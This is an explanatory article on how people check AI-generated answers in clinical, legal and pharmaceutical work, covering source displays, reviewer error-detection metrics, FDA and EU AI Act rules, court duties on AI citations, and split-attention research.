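# Human Review of AI Answers in High-Stakes Work and the Effect of Showing the Source

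## What reviewing an AI answer involves

In human review of AI answers, a person checks what a generative AI system has written before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, law firms and drug manufacturers use these systems to summarise records, draft documents and answer questions, and in much of that work the law or an employer requires the check. The reviewer can accept, correct or reject an answer. Many products now show the source beside the answer so that the reviewer can compare the two without searching through files. This should make checking easier, but it could also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

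A healthy man in his mid-twenties, a patient at a London general practice, was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake to a summary in his record by an AI tool called Annie. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary omitted this and instead listed chest pain, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. It gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City. According to a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), a human reviewer at the practice, a medical summariser, spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

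### The steps of a review

The London reviewer had one document, but a physician admitting a patient with heart failure may face hundreds or thousands of notes, spread over many screens. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) built an AI summary for that situation and had eight physicians use it alongside the full record. Suppose the summary gives the patient's dry weight (the weight without excess fluid) as 80 kilograms. The physician first has to recognize that this is a claim that could be false, and that it contains a number and implies a date.

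The reviewer then has to find the source. Each summary ended with a list of references giving the type and date of the notes behind it, so the physician had to scroll down, identify the note and open it. This step fails surprisingly often. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models on their own tasks. Some links led to a missing page or the wrong one. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in correct academic format. Even with the right document open, participants sometimes had trouble finding the passage. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", got no result, and found the passage only after dropping the last word. Others never found theirs because the model had reworded the original. Participants also checked whether a source was credible by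 looking at the journal or the author's other work. Similarly, some of Verma's physicians wanted to see who had written each note.

The reviewer then compares the claim with the source, and the differences can be small. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes errors by systems that listen to a consultation and write the note. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

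A reviewer has to start from the source to find what is missing, because an omission leaves no sentence to check. One summary in the same collection, for example, left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated general-practice record, over 70 per cent of a standard ten-minute appointment. The AI summaries in that study left out important information less often than the clinicians' own did, so a reviewer may well find nothing missing, but can't know that without reading the record.

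Some omissions come from the design of the tool. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summariser at UC San Diego Health that drew on hospital discharge summaries and on physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits. Every sentence it produced could match its source, and the summary would still omit any fact recorded only in another kind of note. The tool ran on a 2023 model with a tight length limit. A newer model would loosen that limit, but someone would still have to choose which notes to include.

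Last, the reviewer decides whether to accept the answer, errors included. Six of the 16 researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that the model had confused two versions of a product and reasoned that it "doesn't matter". Accepting such an error may be sensible in a side task but often would not be in a patient's record. As the London case shows, the decision must still be entered in the file.

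### Where wrong answers come from

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, it does not look up verified facts, so a fluent and confident answer can still be wrong. Models rarely get grammar wrong because it recurs throughout the training text, but a particular person's birthday may appear there once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their mathematical analysis shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct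 this, but the tests developers use to judge their models mostly reward accuracy alone. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests favour guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and they give no credit for "I don't know".

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents to work from. Before any question arrives, software splits a collection of documents into short chunks and indexes them. A retriever then searches the index for each question and passes the best-matching chunks to the model, which writes its answer from the question and the chunks. The collection can include material that was not in the model's training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news, and its owners can update it. It also gives the reviewer documents to check the answer against. *Retrieval-Augmented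 Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model on its own cannot identify the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right. In newer agentic systems, the model also determines whether to search, what to search for and how often, while older systems followed a fixed sequence.

RAG reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues note that the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing convincing. RAG also adds a new kind of error: the retriever may return an irrelevant document, which the model then uses as though it supported the claim. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) rates retrieval errors as somewhat easier to detect than invention, but warns that they can be subtler because the cited source exists. How easy they are to detect depends on what the reviewer checks.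 Someone who checks only that the source exists will catch an invented citation but miss an irrelevant one.

### Ways of showing the evidence

An evidence display is any part of the screen that shows what an answer rests on. From coarse to fine, the usual kinds are these:

- A document link opens the whole source and leaves the reviewer to find the relevant place. AI search tools such as Perplexity commonly offer this.
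- A source passage is a stretch of the original, cut out and placed near the answer. Elicit, a tool for extracting data from research papers, does this.
- A sentence-level link ties each statement to its own source. The heart-failure summaries came close, but with the references at the bottom; physicians asked for ones that appear when the cursor hovers over the text, to save scrolling.
- Highlighting marks the particular words in the source that bear on the claim.
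- An AI explanation is text that a model writes to say why the answer is right or wrong.

Any of the first four becomes a single-screen display when the answer and its source text are visible together. With a finer display, the software has already done more of the searching, and the reviewer has to see less of the surrounding document. The AI explanation at the end of the list fits there only loosely, because it is also machine-written and can be wrong, like the answer itself.

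The difference is easy to see in an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three news articles on conservation science. One group had the full article as a PDF. A second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, so that even a wrong answer brought up its own best matches. The third saw an explanation from a model under instruction to justify the answer, whether or not the answer was right. (Sometimes the output explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those cases in.)

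### Measuring the reviewer

If a reviewer checks 1,000 AI answers and 50 are wrong, the error detection rate is the share of those 50 that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of the 950 right answers that the reviewer rejects. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, so its rate is 100% minus the error detection rate. Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 judgements that are right.

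| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Skims | 10 | 10 | 20% | 1.1% | 95% |
| Checks, and rejects when in doubt | 40 | 50 | 80% | 5.3% | 94% |
| Checks, and is rarely mistaken | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.1% | 98% |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 950 | 100% | 100% | 5% |

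The reviewer who accepts everything is right 95 per cent of the time and is useless. The doubtful one stops 40 errors and scores a point lower. With one answer in twenty wrong, the arithmetic is

accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − false rejection rate) + 0.05 × error detection rate,

so going from no detection to perfect detection can add only five points, and rejecting one right answer in nineteen takes all five away. The problem gets worse as models improve. If only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the person who never checks scores 99 per cent.

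Speed and confidence are also poor measures of how well someone reviews AI answers. Reviewers work fastest when they accept every answer, and those who miss an error can still feel confident because they do not know they missed it.

Irons and colleagues found this pattern in real reviewers. They deliberately made about 30 per cent of the answers wrong. Overall accuracy was 86 per cent with the full article, 83 per cent with passages and 81 per cent with AI explanations, differences small enough to be chance. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. But the explanation group was far worse at spotting wrong answers. If exactly 30 per cent of the answers each group saw were wrong, the published averages imply that reviewers caught about 74 per cent of the wrong answers with the full article, 81 per cent with passages and 40 per cent with explanations.

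If those implied rates held for the 1,000 answers with 50 wrong, the explanation group would score about 95 per cent on accuracy and the passage group about 84 per cent, even though the explanation group would miss some 30 errors and the passage group only about 10. The passage group would also reject about 150 right answers, which somebody would have to rework. Readers need the false rejection rate alongside the detection rate to see that extra work. These figures are only an illustration, because real reviewers might behave differently when errors are rarer.

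### Load, trust and reliance

The review burden is the time and effort that checking takes, including the rework caused by false rejections. Part of it is cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is thinking about at any moment. Researchers can measure cognitive load by timing people and counting their errors, or by asking them about it. They usually ask with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt. Irons and colleagues used four of its six items, covering mental demand, effort, frustration and how successful people thought they had been.

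The workload that reviewers report can differ from what is measured. The passage and explanation groups reported almost the same workload, 9.7 and 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, but the passage group spent 33 seconds on a correct judgement, compared with 25 for the explanation group, and caught far more errors. The workload questionnaire is especially awkward for review work because one item asks about success, and reviewers cannot see what they missed. Seven of the eight physicians in the heart-failure study said the summaries would save them time. They took 9.45 minutes to complete a 19-item questionnaire about a patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians who relied on the summary more did finish sooner, so the saving may be real for some of them. Accuracy held steady, but Verma and colleagues measured it by scoring answers to clinical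 questions, which doesn't show how many wrong statements in a summary the physicians would catch.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it, while reliance is a behaviour, measured by whether the reviewer accepts the answer. In the CSIRO experiment, all three groups trusted their supporting material about equally, and that trust had almost no correlation with how often people accepted answers (0.06). Trust in the AI that wrote the answers was higher in the explanation group and did correlate with acceptance (0.57). A survey that asked only about trust in the explanations would therefore not have revealed a problem.

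Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other information. It can lead to overreliance, which researchers can count answer by answer. Automation bias itself is a disposition they infer from many such cases, including those where software raised no alarm and the person stopped looking. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an alternative called calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one item of evidence, and looks into any disagreement. He presents this as a concept, not as an observed type of clinician. False confidence occurs when a display itself raises people's trust in wrong answers or their acceptance of them. Detecting it requires a comparison with people who did not have the display.

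### What each kind of evidence can show

Laws and court decisions establish what a reviewer must do, and theory suggests where the reviewer is likely to fail, but neither measures how often reviewers fail. Audits of citations measure how often a source supports the statement attached to it, but not whether a person would notice when it doesn't. Sánchez left out studies that tested a model on stored cases with no clinician involved, for much the same reason.

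Controlled experiments can show that a display caused a change in error detection, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and choose who sees which display. However, they often use lay participants and far more errors than a working system would produce. Trials with clinicians test the people who would do the reviewing, though sometimes very few of them. Tests of a changed procedure can show whether, for example, a different order of work helps, at least in the setting where it was tried. Records of everyday use reflect real stakes and fatigue, but they usually include no count of the errors that everyone missed. The false diabetes diagnosis in London, for example, was discovered because a nurse happened to ask about it at a routine blood test.

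## What regulators and courts require of the reviewer

The law usually specifies who must check an AI answer, and sometimes what the check must establish, but rarely how well the reviewer must perform. This is true of American guidance on software for clinicians, a warning letter to an American drug maker, the European Union's AI Act, and the duties of lawyers who file papers in court. The AI Act and the court rules are binding, while the guidance is a regulator's interpretation of a statute and the letter was sent to a single company.

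### Software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In December 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. As the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program stays outside device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

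1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or more generally, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
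4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that analyzes a CT scan is a device, but software that works from the radiologist's written report can fall outside regulation. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a continuous stream of readings counts as a pattern. Tools are also devices if they advise patients instead of clinicians, or if they are meant to replace or direct a clinician's judgement.

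The fourth criterion in effect substitutes the clinician's review for the FDA's. Software that fails it is still lawful, but the FDA oversees it as a device, which can mean it needs clearance or approval before it is sold. Because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians actually review anything. Whether they do has to be tested in trials.

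To make the review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients, along with the information it needs and how to obtain it. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether it suits a particular patient. All of this can go in the labelling, the documentation that comes with the product. The output itself should give relevant facts about the patient and flag what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value. The recommendations don't require everything to appear on a single screen, and developers may take a different approach if it still enables independent review.

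In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program counts as a medical device depends largely on whether its users can get to the source. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in patients with a similar diagnosis and background. The FDA does not regard the one for cancer drugs as a device, because it identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and points out which ones best match the patient. The one for depression treatments is a device, because its users cannot get the full reports and are not told which studies best match the patient. Another program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, is also a device, even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its developer discloses too little about the inputs, the datasets and the variables behind each recommendation.

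These requirements suit a program that applies one method to every patient, but they help less with a generated summary. If the summary of a heart-failure patient's record gives the dry weight as 80 kilograms, the physician can't verify that number from a description of the training data and needs to see the note it came from. The FDA's request for patient-specific information partly addresses this need, but the agency does not ask developers to link each sentence to its source.

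The FDA recognises that showing more information can make review harder. It advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available. It adds that "in some cases" they may need usability testing to find out whether they have met the fourth criterion. It does not specify which cases, how many clinicians should take part, or what result would count as a pass. A usability test could show that clinicians find the evidence easily without showing whether they would notice a wrong recommendation.

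In the guidance, the FDA also divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. It expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion, however much evidence it shows. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can stay outside regulation, but one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

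This rule covers urgent decisions, but clinicians also run out of time on ordinary ones. In the examples that pass, the FDA assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to understand the underlying guidelines or studies. A general practitioner who needs seven minutes of a ten-minute appointment to read the record may not have enough time left for that, even if the decision could safely wait a week.

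The new guidance rests on the same statutory framework as the FDA's earlier guidance, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency has changed how it applies that framework since the previous final version, issued in 2022. That version drew criticism, Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and the new one is more permissive about single recommendations. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main differences. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes the clinician's review more important, because a clinician has to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation without comparing it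 with anything.

According to the National Law Review, the agency also removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, and added time pressure and the level of automation to its discussion of the fourth. A correction on 29 January deleted another reference to time-critical decisions. But in several of the worked examples, urgency is still a reason that software fails "Criterion 3 or 4".

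### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. They found insects and filth in the building and learned that the firm released products without testing them for microbes. The firm had also used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA responded with a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). DLA Piper, in *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), calls this the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI.

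The letter's main citation was under 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the regulations on good manufacturing practice. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* summarises this provision as requiring a company's quality unit, which is responsible for making sure its drugs meet the required standards, to review and approve all procedures and specifications. The duty applies regardless of who or what wrote the document. The FDA told the firm that it must review AI-generated documents to ensure that they are accurate and comply with the regulations. If the firm resumes production with AI's help, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent, which covers advice as well as finished documents.

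The firm's other failure would have been harder for a reviewer to catch. It had distributed drugs without process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. The firm told investigators it did not know about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. Only a reviewer who already knew the regulations, or read them separately, would have noticed the omission. According to RAPS, in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, the letter's overarching theme is the firm's lack of basic knowledge of manufacturing practice.

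The Purolea case does not settle how much review would have been enough because, according to ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, the quality unit had not independently reviewed the documents at all. One quality manager might read a procedure from start to finish and sign it, while another might check each temperature and limit against the original test data. Both could claim to have reviewed and cleared it. The instruction to "ensure" accuracy favours the second approach, but it describes the result of a good review and not the work needed to achieve it. The FDA also did not require the AI agent to show its sources.

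### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to what it calls high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices. Others are intended for listed uses, which include recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it at work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool would be a deployer.

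The opening paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

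Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
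- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Laws rarely name automation bias, but the Act does, and it singles out systems that inform human decisions as a particular concern. However, it only requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias. A provider might try to do this with a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen, and reviewers who know about the bias can still accept a wrong answer. The Act's list also mentions interpretation tools, which is the closest it comes to an evidence display. An AI explanation could be one of those tools, but in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the group with AI explanations caught far fewer wrong answers than the group with source passages.

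Under paragraph 5, if a system identifies a person from biometric data, such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them caught 80 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 4 per cent would get past both. Two people looking at the same misleading photographs will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

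The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a junior employee may recognise a wrong answer but lack the power to overrule it. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, although the article does not mention time. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, in most cases for at least six months. These logs can help investigators reconstruct what the system did, but they would show whether a reviewer opened the source only if the provider had designed them to record it.

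None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The law also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

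Technical standards could eventually give "effectively overseen" a more precise meaning. A system that conforms to an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

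The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, state that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, such as having a person approve every output, because the system's intended purpose stays the same. The Act does exempt some systems on the list of high-risk uses, including those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improve work a person has already completed. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) notes that the type of human involvement may help to show that a system fits this exemption.

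Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for a broad range of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would also treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A chatbot sold as an all-purpose office tool could therefore come under Article 14.

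The consultation on these guidelines closed in July, but the Commission had still not adopted them by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which would be the more natural place to explain what effective oversight involves.

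### Lawyers who sign court filings

A lawyer's duty to check court filings is older than generative AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and the court can sanction a lawyer whose inquiry was inadequate.

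In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer had cited a case that ChatGPT invented. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that these exist and are valid. In England, the High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports or the databases of reputable legal publishers, before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research.

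These rulings are more concrete than the FDA's letter because they specify something the reviewer has to do. They also suggest why a lawyer would need to read beyond a source passage shown beside the answer. The passage may come from a real case and match the AI's statement word for word, but still be the losing side's argument, which the judge summarised before rejecting it, or part of a decision that a higher court later overturned.

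Reading the cited cases is an effective check for invented ones, because anyone who looks for an invented case will fail to find it. Invented cases still appear in court filings, which suggests that some lawyers do not look. Reading is less reliable when the case is real but the AI has slightly overstated what the court decided. Careful lawyers might disagree about whether a summary overstates a decision. The test under Rule 11 is whether the inquiry was reasonable, so an honest mistake does not automatically violate the rule.

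The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) that, for work outside the courtroom, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set and finding those summaries accurate.

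### What counts as enough

| Rule | Expected of the reviewer | Expected of the screen | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on clinical software | Ability to review the basis of a recommendation without relying mainly on it | Relevant patient information and any missing data; the rest can go in the labelling | How much time is sufficient, and when to run a usability test |
| US drug manufacturing rule, as applied in the warning letter | Review and clearance of AI output by the quality unit | Nothing specific | How closely to check each document |
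| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, and awareness of automation bias | Suitable interface tools | What makes oversight effective |
| Lawyers' duties in court | Reading the authorities and confirming that they are valid | Nothing specific | How far to check beyond that |

None of these rules sets an error detection rate or a minimum time per item. Only the FDA mentions testing a display's usability with its users, and it sets no pass mark. There are reasons not to set such standards. A detection rate suitable for drug doses would be excessive for office correspondence, and a minimum time would penalise experts who work quickly. Measuring detection also requires answers whose errors are already known. A company could still test its reviewers on such answers, but none of the four rules expressly requires it to.

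American and European rules on medical software also give the reviewer opposite roles. In the United States, a developer can avoid device regulation partly because a clinician is able to review the software's recommendations. In the EU, a provider cannot use human review to avoid high-risk status, and must support that review if its system is classified as high-risk. More depends on the clinician in the United States, because a regulator may not have scrutinized a recommendation that the clinician fails to question.

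In all four settings, the easiest evidence of compliance to collect is paperwork, such as product labelling, a training certificate or a signature. This paperwork would look the same whether a reviewer catches 20 or 80 per cent of errors. The Bar Association's contract example comes closest to counting errors, because the lawyer compares a sample of summaries with the originals. But the comparison measures the tool's accuracy rather than the reviewer's, and a lawyer who then stops checking will catch none of the errors in the remaining summaries.

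## Why showing the source could help or harm

A physician who doubts the dry weight in an AI summary can open the original note in another window or, with a single-screen display, look at it beside the summary. The single-screen display is quicker, but it is harder to predict whether it helps physicians catch more errors, and the relevant theories make conflicting predictions. Most of these theories come from other tasks, such as learning from diagrams, flying aircraft and searching images, so they need some adapting before they apply to AI answers. Researchers have since tested some of the predictions directly on AI answers.

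### Comparing two texts

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed with Paul Chandler and others, is based on the limits of working memory. Sánchez puts its capacity at about four chunks of information. A chunk can hold more for someone who knows the subject, because long-term memory groups familiar details into patterns. If a page's layout makes people do work that isn't part of the task, that work uses some of the same capacity.

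*Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1999) describes how people learn from a diagram when its explanation is in a different place. They hold a piece of the text in memory, search the diagram for the part it refers to, and repeat this until everything makes sense. They learn less than they would if each piece of text were next to its part of the diagram, and this loss is called the split-attention effect. In an experiment on electrical wiring, giving each element of the diagram the same colour as the words describing it reduced the search without moving anything. Highlighting the matching words in a source document should work similarly.

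Someone checking an AI answer also has to hold part of one text in memory while searching another. They can easily remember "80 kilograms" while switching windows, but will find it much harder to remember that one drug went from 2.5 to 5 milligrams, a second was halved and a third was stopped because of high potassium. Showing the answer and its source on one screen should therefore help most when the answer is complicated. Ginns (2006) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies. Placing related material together improved learning by 0.78 standard deviations when the material was complex and by 0.28 when it was simple, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance.

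The same theory gives a reason to show less. According to the redundancy effect, people learn better from one source than from two when each makes sense alone and one merely repeats the other. Kalyuga and colleagues used a diagram to teach 34 trade apprentices and trainees about solder. Those who only heard the explanation did better than those who only read it, but those who heard and read the same words did not have this advantage.

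A correct answer repeats its source, but whether that makes the source redundant depends on what the reader is trying to do. A physician who only wants to know the dry weight needs either the summary or the note, while one who has to decide whether the summary is right needs both. Jang, Schunn and Nokes (2011) explain that separate displays hinder learning when the materials are meaningful only together. This is true of an answer and its source when someone is checking the answer. For a reviewer who does not intend to check, the whole source is redundant. For one who does, the redundancy effect applies to material the comparison does not need, such as a second passage containing the same fact or an AI explanation that paraphrases the passage next to it.

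The evidence for the split-attention effect is substantial but uneven. *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) pooled 58 comparisons with 2,426 participants and found an average advantage of 0.63 standard deviations for integrated layouts. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical learner with an integrated layout would score higher than about 74 per cent of learners with a separated one. Several later experiments found no such advantage. In *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (Zhang, de Koning and Paas, 2024), 146 university students studied on a screen how the kidney works, with the text either beside the picture or within it, at a large or small size. Neither layout nor size affected how much the students remembered or understood, or how much unnecessary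 effort they reported.

Zhang and colleagues expected the integrated layout to lose its advantage at the small size, because densely packed information is harder to search. Their experiment didn't confirm this, but the concern is sensible for anyone trying to fit an answer, three passages and an explanation on a laptop screen.

It is also unclear why integrated layouts help when they do. In *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, Pouw and colleagues (2019) tested whether distance alone is responsible, first in simple tasks with pictures and then with realistic learning materials. Zhang and colleagues note that the realistic materials did not produce the effect. In *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) reviewed whether integrated layouts reduce unnecessary load, as the theory holds. Most of the studies that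 measured load did not confirm this. A display could therefore make reviewers more accurate without making the work feel easier.

The prediction also depends on expertise. Zhang and colleagues report that the split-attention effect tends to appear when learners know little about the subject, and that extra support can set knowledgeable learners back. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. More support improved results by about half a standard deviation for learners with little prior knowledge and worsened them by slightly less for those with a lot.

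Doctors and lawyers can still need to see the source. "Expertise" in this research means knowledge of the particular task, not professional standing, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out. A senior cardiologist meeting a patient for the first time is a novice about that patient's record. A family doctor who has treated the patient for ten years may find a passage on a long-standing diagnosis a hindrance.

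All of these studies measured learning, usually from text and pictures. A reviewer compares two pieces of text and has to notice when they disagree, but doesn't need to remember either afterwards. Learners and reviewers both have to search for matching parts, so it is reasonable to expect a single-screen display to make comparison quicker. But an average learning gain of 0.63 standard deviations can't be converted into an error detection rate. Nor does the theory predict whether reviewers will use the effort they save to check more closely or to move on to the next answer.

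### Whether a check is worth the time

Reviewers also have to decide whether to check at all. A simple way to model this is to suppose that they check when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the effort checking takes. L and c are easy to compare when both are measured in minutes.

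Suppose the reviewer thinks that 5 per cent of answers are wrong, expects a check to find 80 per cent of errors, and knows that each missed error takes an hour to put right. The expected benefit of checking an answer is 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. The check is therefore worth doing if the note is already on the screen and the comparison takes 30 seconds, but not if the reviewer has to spend 5 minutes finding the note.

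Suppose the citation reassures the reviewer into believing that only 1 per cent of answers are wrong. The benefit of checking then falls to 0.48 minutes, or about 29 seconds, which is less than the 30 seconds the comparison takes. Showing the source can thus make checking ten times faster and still leave the reviewer with no apparent reason to do it.

| Situation | Believed chance of error | Loss the reviewer counts | Benefit of checking | Cost of checking | Check? |
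|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source in another file | 5% | 60 min | 2 min 24 s | 5 min | No |
| Source beside the answer | 5% | 60 min | 2 min 24 s | 30 s | Yes |
| Source beside the answer, and the citation reassures | 1% | 60 min | 29 s | 30 s | No |
| Source beside the answer, but someone else bears most of the loss | 5% | 10 min | 24 s | 30 s | No |

The reviewer in the third row is mistaken about how often the answers are wrong. If 5 per cent are still wrong, checking 1,000 answers would take a little over 8 hours and catch 40 errors, saving 40 hours of rework, so a reviewer who skips the checks loses about 32 hours net. If the citations did mean that only 1 per cent of answers were wrong, skipping would be about right on these figures. The value of checking therefore depends heavily on how often a cited source supports its answer.

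In the last row, the reviewer's belief is accurate but the incentive is wrong. The person checking a discharge summary spends the 30 seconds, while most of the harm from a wrong dose falls on the patient. A conscientious reviewer will count that harm, but a tired one with forty summaries left may not count all of it. By contrast, a lawyer who could face sanctions for citing an invented case has a large L, so even a tedious search is worth the time.

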